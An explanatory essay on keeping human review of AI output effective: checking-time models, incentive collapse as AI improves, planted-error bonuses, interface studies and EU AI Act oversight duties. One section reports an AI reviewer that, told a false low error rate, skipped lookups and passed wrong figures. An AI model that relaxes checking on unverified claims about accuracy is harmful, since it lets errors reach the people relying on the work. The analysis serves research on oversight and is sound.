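Ordinary review is a poor substitute for an audit because hurried reviewers can miss mistakes. Reviewers who spend 12.3 minutes on each draft catch 92% of mistakes, so they would need to review about 385 drafts without finding one to give the same confidence as an audit. Reviewers who spend 0.8 minutes catch 15% and would need about 2,300. As people sensibly check less, finding no mistakes becomes much weaker evidence that the AI is still accurate enough to justify less checking.

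The audited drafts must also resemble the ones the employer plans to stop checking, because an average can be misleading. *The Checking Problem* (2026) tested AI models on workflows for regulated firms. One model was right 92.7% of the time across all the workflows but only 31.9% of the time at reconciling accounts. Within that task, it did no better than chance at saying whether there was a discrepancy and was much worse at giving the amount. A demonstration limited to whether the accounts matched could have made the model look more useful than it was.

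A reviewer who is unsure of the error rate can decide how long to check by averaging the rates they consider possible, weighted by probability. This works because the expected loss from missed mistakes is proportional to the error rate. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the rate is 0.5% and a 10% chance that it is 10% should check for 2.7 minutes, as if the rate were 1.45%. If they were sure the rate was 0.5%, they would have no reason to check at all. A small chance that the AI is bad at a new kind of work can therefore justify checking that work.

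### AI reviewers that checked everything or nothing

Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each draft was a financial brief on three companies, based on filings made after the models' training data had been collected. In some drafts, Lijo planted one wrong figure. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so nine lookups covered the whole brief. According to the prompt, each lookup took three minutes and a missed mistake would lose ten hours.

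Checking everything therefore took 27 minutes and was worth it when the error rate was above 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, its checking closely matched this calculation. At 2%, it checked nothing in three quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and at 10% or higher it always did. In 96% of the 120 reviews, it made either no lookups or all nine.

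The model instead predicts a gradual increase in checking. Partial checks would have been useful, since the reviewer caught 32% of the planted mistakes when Lijo limited it to one lookup and 48% with three. It seems to have had some idea of where to look, because it chose the line containing the mistake about twice as often as random choice would have. But partial checks would have saved less than a minute per draft at an error rate of 2%, and about four minutes at 5%.

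Lijo then gave the reviewer drafts with a true error rate of 30%, but told it the rate was 3%. It made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the drafts. When told the true rate, it checked every draft and passed no wrong figures. Based on the times given in the prompt, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of later trouble.

In another 40 reviews, Lijo warned the reviewer to treat claims about the AI's record as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. Wrong figures still got through in 17.5% of briefs, too close to 22.5% to show that the warning helped.

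Whenever the reviewer missed a mistake, it was because it had not looked at the relevant line. In all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people do this less reliably.

The experiment tested only one AI model, so it provides no direct evidence about people. The prompt stated the costs explicitly, and the model may have done the sums just to follow instructions. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when mistakes are rare, because only one draft in the 5% condition contained a mistake and none in the 2% condition did.

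Lijo had also planned to study mistakes that the AI made by itself, but Claude Haiku 5.5 made none in 140 briefs. Its error rate was therefore below 2.1% with 95% confidence, and about 67 error-free briefs would have been enough to show that it was below the 4.5% threshold. When Lijo said nothing about the error rate, the reviewer checked every line of 20 of these briefs and found nothing to correct. Having Haiku write them and Sonnet review them cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write them alone.

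### Systematic checking can make the finished work worse

The constant escaped-error rate depends heavily on the formula for finding mistakes, which suits a random search that covers some places twice. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, thought the formula fairly realistic for many military searches but saw "definite drawbacks" in others, and solved the problem for detection curves in general. A reviewer who works through a draft line by line wastes less effort than the formula assumes. Morse calculates that with just enough effort to cover the area once, a perfectly regular search is certain to find the target, while a random one has a 63% chance.

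Suppose a systematic reviewer needs ten minutes to read a whole draft and recognises any mistake on reaching it. The average time to find a mistake is still five minutes, but every minute of checking is now equally useful. The reviewer should therefore read the whole draft if the error rate is above 10 ÷ 590, or 1.7%, and none of it if the rate is lower.

| Error rate | Random search: best time | Random search: escaped errors | Systematic search: best time | Systematic search: escaped errors |
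|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 10 min | 0% |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 0.85% | 10 min | 0% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | 0 min | 1% |

With systematic checking, improving the AI from a 2% error rate to 1% makes the finished work worse, although the total time lost per draft falls from 10.2 minutes to six. The dip in Dell'Acqua's model has the same cause, since its examinations also reveal the truth for certain. The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment was also closer to systematic checking. It caught every planted mistake with nine lookups, so it would have let no errors through at error rates above the 4.5% threshold and nearly all of them through at rates well below it.

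Studies of factory inspection suggest that people sometimes search systematically. Researchers had already calculated the best inspection speed for random and systematic search, in *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* and *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy*. In *Human performance in sampling inspection* (1979), a model of systematic search closely matched when 60 students stopped inspecting. In *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance*, the ten people tested behaved optimally in some respects, such as stopping after a whole number of scans. Reading a report for errors is a different task from scanning a part for scratches, and reviewers may switch between methods.

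Reviewers also can't find some mistakes, however long they check. If a fifth of mistakes are like this, escaped errors in the original example fall from 2.8% to 1.2% and then 1.0% as the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2% and then 1%. In that case, a better AI improves the finished work even while people are still checking it.

The finding about over-trust depends less on the method of checking. Lijo proves that, for any detection curve, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate and does what seems best given that estimate spends no more time than one who knows the true rate, and lets through at least as many mistakes. The size of the resulting loss does depend on the curve.

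### Several mistakes in one draft

A long report can contain several mistakes. The formulas still work if each mistake takes its own random time to find and does its own damage, with *q* as the average number of mistakes per draft. But the reviewer must keep looking after finding one, and people often do this badly. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews more than 50 years of research showing that radiologists are more likely to miss an abnormality if they have already found another. In *Satisfaction of search*, a more recent image-inspection experiment, this seems to have happened partly because people stopped looking sooner after finding a first target.

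If no draft had more than one mistake, it would make sense to stop checking after finding the first. Lijo shows that the rate of escaped errors would then rise as the AI improves instead of staying constant. It would go from 0.60% when the AI's error rate is 30% to 0.77% at 10% and 0.84% at 2%, so the finished work would get slightly worse.

*More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) models a draft as a list of claims, from which a reviewer checks a random sample. If a draft makes 100 claims, two of them false, a reviewer who checks ten will find nothing wrong 81% of the time. Suppose the reviewer expected 90% of drafts to have no false claims and the rest to have two each. A draft that passes this check is then about 92% likely to have none, so the reviewer has learned very little about the draft as a whole by doing a tenth of the work of a full check.

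### What the reviewer knows, pays and can do instead

Reviewers also need to know how long mistakes take to find, and they may judge this poorly. Hunt and colleagues, in *Abstracts of Scottish Vision Group 2023 Meeting*, found that when people gave up searching was unrelated to how much extra time helped them find the target. But Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, found that when people got no feedback about misses, the average time it took to find targets affected when they gave up. People may do better when they can see the trade-offs clearly. In *Humans trade off search costs and accuracy*, participants chose between targets that were easier to find and targets that were easier to judge, and earned only slightly less than the best possible amount.

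If rarity makes mistakes harder to find, as the baggage-screening experiments suggest, κ rises as the AI improves. Suppose it doubles to ten minutes by the time the error rate reaches 2%. The threshold *q*† also doubles, so the best checking time is 1.7 minutes instead of 4.3, and twice as many mistakes escape. The client receives worse work than when the AI's error rate was 10%, even though the reviewer has chosen the best checking time. For the same reason, *Flow-by-Flow* warns that verifying very accurate output can take more effort.

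If a missed mistake wastes ten hours but only one of those hours is the reviewer's, *q*† rises from 0.85% to 10%, so checking even the worst AI in the example is not worth this reviewer's time.

Some reviewers have options besides trusting or checking. Readers of scientific papers can also ignore a paper, and *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) shows that it can be best to ignore the least reliable papers, trust the most reliable and verify those in between. If verifying takes enough effort, readers should never do it. Workers may also be able to do the task without AI, so quicker checking may not improve quality. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a worker who becomes somewhat better at spotting an AI's mistakes may switch from doing the work by hand to checking the AI's work. If the worker still misses too many mistakes, the employer ends up worse off.

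## Keeping people checking an AI that is rarely wrong: pay, planted errors and interface design

Reviewers do the checking but suffer little of the harm from mistakes they miss, so one remedy is to pay them for accurate work. However, this gets more expensive as the AI improves, as Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described in a 2025 paper, *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*.

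### Why paying for accuracy becomes expensive

Suppose the AI's error rate is *q*, a check costs the reviewer *k* in effort, and a check finds a mistake that is there with probability *s*. The employer pays *w* for each finished draft that is correct and nothing for one that is wrong. Someone who approves everything unread is right with probability 1 − *q*, and someone who checks is right with probability 1 − *q* + *qs*. Checking therefore raises the reviewer's expected pay by *wqs*, and is worth the effort only if

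*w* ≥ *k* ÷ (*q* · *s*)

If a check costs the reviewer $1 and finds 80% of mistakes, checking is worthwhile only if the payment per correct draft is at least $12.50 at an error rate of 10%, $125 at 1% and $1,250 at 0.1%. Because the AI is nearly always right, the reviewer collects this payment on nearly every draft, so at a 1% error rate the employer pays about $125 per draft for $1 of effort.

The next table shows the employer's average cost per draft, counting pay and an assumed loss of $1,000 for each escaped mistake.

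| AI error rate | Employer pays for accuracy, reviewer checks | Nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $32.25 | $100 |
| 4% | $39.00 | $40 |
| 1% | $126.75 | $10 |
| 0.1% | $1,249.95 | $1 |

This employer is better off with an AI that is wrong 10% of the time than one that is wrong 4% of the time. At a 1% error rate, the employer does best by dropping human review, even though a $1 check would prevent $8 of harm on average. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, says firms may respond in similar ways, by limiting or delaying their use of advanced AI, relying on it entirely and accepting occasional failures, or preferring a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

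In the table, choosing a less accurate AI makes sense only because paying for accuracy is so expensive. The choice also has little experimental support, since the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment got about as many decisions right with either imperfect AI.

Wharton also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose an AI is wrong in 1% of drafts overall, but all its mistakes fall in a recognisable tenth of the drafts, where its error rate is 10%. If the employer pays to have only that tenth reviewed, its average cost is about $3 per draft, compared with $10 with no review. The same reasoning supports selective automation, and it works only if people can tell in advance where the AI is weak.

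### Which payments run into the paradox

Yin, Su and Li (2026) generalise the result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. They let reviewers choose how hard to work, and prove that if pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort is at least *C*/*q*, where *C* depends on the effort. They conclude that even with more complicated schemes, including random spot checks and bonuses for agreeing with other reviewers, the expected payment to a reviewer who is indifferent to risk must still grow at least in proportion to log(1/*q*).

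These results assume, among other things, that pay can never fall below zero, and an employer might be able to avoid these assumptions. At an error rate of 1%, an employer could instead pay a flat $1.25 per draft and charge the reviewer $125 for each escaped mistake. A reviewer who checks would lose an average of $0.25 per draft in penalties, leaving $1 to cover the effort. At 0.1%, the flat fee would stay the same but the penalty would have to be $1,250, so one missed mistake would wipe out the pay for 1,000 drafts, which few employees would accept.

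The proof of the general result also requires a single payment rule to keep people working at every error rate, however low. An employer that knows the error rate can adjust the rule. At 1%, it could pay a $221 bonus for every batch of 100 drafts with no escaped mistakes, just enough to make checking every draft worthwhile. Pay would average about $1.81 per draft. At 0.1%, a bonus of about $2,217 for a batch of 1,000 would cost nearly the same per draft on average. But a careful reviewer would lose the bonus on almost one batch in five through bad luck, and the employer would have to find out about every escaped mistake.

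An employer could also pay for corrections instead of correct drafts. At an error rate of 1%, a reward of $125 for each real mistake corrected would motivate reviewers to check, and would cost an average of $1 per draft. At 0.1%, the reward would have to be $1,250, but the average cost would still be $1 per draft. The high cost in the paradox therefore comes from paying people for drafts that the AI got right. But someone would have to confirm that each correction was needed, and a reviewer might check over a thousand drafts before earning anything.

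### How planted errors work

Yin and colleagues propose a way to make such rewards frequent and easy to verify. The employer plants mistakes in a share *ρ* of the drafts, without saying which, and pays a bonus *b* for each planted mistake that the reviewer corrects. Checking is then worthwhile if

*b* ≥ *k* ÷ (*ρ* · *s*)

If the employer plants mistakes in 5% of drafts, the bonus in the example is $25, whether the AI itself is wrong 10% of the time or 0.1%. Reviewers earn the bonus on 4% of drafts, so it costs an average of $1 per draft. Leaving aside the cost of preparing and reviewing the planted drafts, the employer's average cost per draft falls to $21 at an error rate of 10%, $9 at 4% and $3 at 1%. At 0.1% it is $1.20, so this employer would still do slightly better with no review.

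In the full model, reviewers choose how hard to work on each draft. In its simplest version, a reviewer who puts in effort *e* catches a share *e* of mistakes, at a cost of *e*²/2. Reviewers then do best to set *e* = *ρb*, where *ρ* is the share of planted mistakes and *b* is the bonus, so doubling either doubles the catch rate, until it reaches 100%.

Reviewers must not be able to recognise a planted mistake without checking the draft. How hard they work on an ordinary draft depends on how likely they think it is to contain a planted mistake. In the simplest version of the model, if they think this is 20% less likely for ordinary drafts than for the average draft, their effort on ordinary drafts falls by 20%. If they can always tell which drafts contain planted mistakes, they have no reason to check ordinary ones.

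An employer can create planted mistakes by altering the AI's output, or reuse real mistakes that people have already found. Real mistakes are harder to recognise as plants, but a better AI makes fewer of them. An older AI's mistakes may also differ from the new one's, so the bonus could lead reviewers to look for the wrong things. Yin and colleagues think altered output can still work if finding the mistake takes much more effort than correcting it, as in proofreading. With numbers, a very small change may look acceptable to a careful reviewer, while a large one is easy to recognise as planted.

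The model also assumes that reviewers never change a correct answer. On yes-or-no questions, a reviewer could earn every bonus by reversing all of the AI's answers without reading them. An employer would therefore have to include answers it knows to be correct and reward reviewers for leaving them unchanged.

Drafts with planted errors take time to prepare and review but produce no useful work. The employer must also remove any planted error the reviewer misses, or the test will leave a mistake in the final version. That is easy in a practice report, but a false figure in a live medical record could do harm before anyone removes it.

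Airports already use software called threat image projection, which adds weapons and other threats to X-ray images of real bags. Screeners learn afterwards whether they caught them. Airports use the software to train and test screeners and keep them alert, whereas Yin and colleagues focus on the bonus. But planted threats may help even without a bonus, because they make threats less rare. Bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped in this way in Wolfe and colleagues' baggage-screening experiments.

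Employers have reasons both to plant fewer mistakes and to plant more. A reviewer who cares only about average pay will work equally hard for a $25 bonus on 5% of drafts or a $250 bonus on 0.5%. The rarer, larger bonus wastes fewer drafts, so it is cheaper in the model by Yin and colleagues. But if people miss mistakes because they seldom see any, planting them in 0.5% of drafts might do little good.

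Yin and colleagues tested their method only in simulations. They simulated a researcher who pays people to correct AI-generated labels, then uses the labels to estimate a statistic. Their method produced estimates as precise as those from methods that paid for accuracy, for about 80% less money on election survey data and about 70% less on protein data. The simulated reviewers responded to pay as the theory assumes, so these savings depend on real people doing the same, which the experiments did not test. The method still did better when the simulated reviewers valued the bonus at only 25% to 75% of what the employer expected.

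In the closest experiment with real people, by Holstein and colleagues, many participants who chose to solve an image themselves for a bonus still gave the AI's answer. With planted mistakes, they would earn nothing by repeating the AI's answer.

### Steps that make people think first

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step people must complete before continuing, designed to make them think about an AI's answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such steps reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did. But people often found the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome.

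Ghosh and colleagues tested two kinds of forcing question on 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. In three tasks, the plan contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, and the draft repeated it. One group had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan. Another chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth got no extra questions.

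People who considered assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who considered what might change, a statistically significant difference. But neither group differed significantly from people who were given no extra questions, so this comparison does not show that either kind of question is better than none.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, is hard to interpret. It shows the assumptions group doing worse than the group with no questions, but it also shows people doing better on the faulty drafts than on the correct ones, the opposite of the unadjusted results. This could be because the analysis swapped right and wrong answers. If so, it would support the assumptions questions.

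In separate interviews with 12 people, the questions made those who had skipped the plan go back and read it, and many also returned to the source material. The group that answered both kinds of question found them more helpful than the other groups did but was not significantly better at catching errors, so asking people which questions helped would have been a poor way to choose between them.

Three of the five drafts were faulty, so people who looked carefully had a good chance of finding an error. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether forcing questions would still work after someone had answered them for hundreds of correct drafts. By then the answers might be as automatic as the operators' log entries that Bainbridge described.

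### Displays that make an agent's work easier to check

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make checking quicker for users of Magentic-UI, an AI agent that uses a web browser and records each step it takes.

They began by watching 12 employees of a technology company use the existing display, which lists the agent's actions with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets. The person and the agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. The employees found the list long and repetitive, and missed small errors that changed the answer.

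The researchers then tried three shorter displays with another 12 people. When the agent's answer was wrong, people noticed 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks were not balanced across the displays, so some of this gap may come from differences in task difficulty. But people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and the flowchart drew attention to that process.

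For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list with links to the relevant parts of the record. Another 12 people each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Seconds taken when they caught a wrong answer | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

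The four-point gain in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the catch rate did not change. The two extra correct judgements came from people rejecting fewer right answers.

The new display may have raised confidence because it repeated the agent's mistakes. If the agent wrongly counted a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick next to it. Links to the evidence made it quicker to check what the agent had considered, but people also needed to know what it had missed. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in the catch rate.

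Other displays have done better, such as the debt-collection assistant that cited passages in the case documents and the fact-checking evidence shown without an AI verdict. Displays therefore seem more likely to help when they let people draw their own conclusions from the source material than when they show how the AI reached its conclusion.

### Making someone liable for escaped mistakes

The law can also give people a reason to check by making them pay for the harm from mistakes they let through. In the earlier example, a reviewer who is liable for $1,000 for each mistake that gets through will make a $1 check whenever the error rate is above 0.125%, which is when the check prevents more harm than it costs.

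*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares this with making the AI's developer liable. In its model, an expert such as a doctor or lawyer receives an AI recommendation about a risky action, such as surgery or going to trial. The expert can pay to check the recommendation, and the check reveals a hallucination with probability *m*. If the expert is liable, they check and act in the way that is best for society, given how accurate the AI is. But the expert cannot see how much the developer has invested in accuracy, so the developer gains nothing from investing and does not improve the AI.

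If the developer is liable, it has a reason to improve the AI, but the expert has less reason to check. An expert with a reputation to protect may still check, or may avoid the AI. Checking also weakens the developer's incentive. If experts catch a share *m* of hallucinations, the developer's gain from a more accurate AI is proportional to 1 − *m*, so catching 80% of hallucinations reduces that gain by 80%. Experts who get better at checking can therefore end up with a less accurate AI.

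The better liability rule can change as AI improves. Making experts liable is best only when their checking is essential. Once the basic technology is accurate enough to use without checking, De Chiara and colleagues find it better to make the developer liable, which leads to a more accurate AI. In between, there can be a harmful period when the AI is good enough for experts to stop checking but society would still benefit if they continued.

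This model assumes that experts judge the AI's accuracy correctly. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) considers users who overestimate it. Full user liability is best in this second model too when users judge accuracy correctly, but users who overestimate it put in too little effort even though they are liable, because they expect to cause less harm than they will. A manufacturer can also profit from their mistake by choosing a level of accuracy that is not the best for society. Making the manufacturer share the liability can reduce this problem, and under some conditions it leads users to put in more effort. However, "effort" here means working out what is at stake in a decision, such as whether a patient would benefit from treatment, not checking the AI's prediction.

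Neither paper tests its conclusions on real users. Liability is likely to work better for a lawyer in sole practice than for an employee of a large firm. A firm that pays the damages has a strong reason to want careful checks, but it still has to motivate the employee to make them.

### Ending review, and laws that require it

Employers can also audit a sample of drafts instead of reviewing every one, once a check costs more than the harm it prevents. This happens sooner if reviewers introduce mistakes of their own, as they did in the experiments with recruiters and fact-checkers. However, some employers will not be free to switch to sampling.

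The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and the courts. This requirement still applies when a system's error rate becomes very low. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, explains that Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also remain alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

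These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to the systems covered by Annex I.

Bauer points out that Article 14 requires people to be able to override the system, and that this is hard for a regulator to verify. A regulator can much more easily confirm that an organisation has assigned and trained someone, but training does not guarantee that they will notice a mistake. Bauer cites a trial by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which 40 clinicians used AI to help diagnose knee ligament injuries from scans. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors the clinicians made with AI to automation bias.

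Reviewers also need enough time. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that Article 14 assumes they can scrutinise everything they approve, which growing volumes could make impossible. It calculates that if the work to be reviewed grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the point at which they can no longer keep up by only 2.6 years. The paper proposes limiting how much work enters review in fields such as patent applications and court filings, where anyone can submit more. It estimates, from assumed, not measured, growth rates, that this would give reviewers a median of about three more years.

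Regulators could use planted errors to help test whether oversight works. If an organisation's reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted mistakes, their true catch rate for mistakes of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. The test would have to run during ordinary work, because reviewers may check more carefully when they know an inspector is watching.
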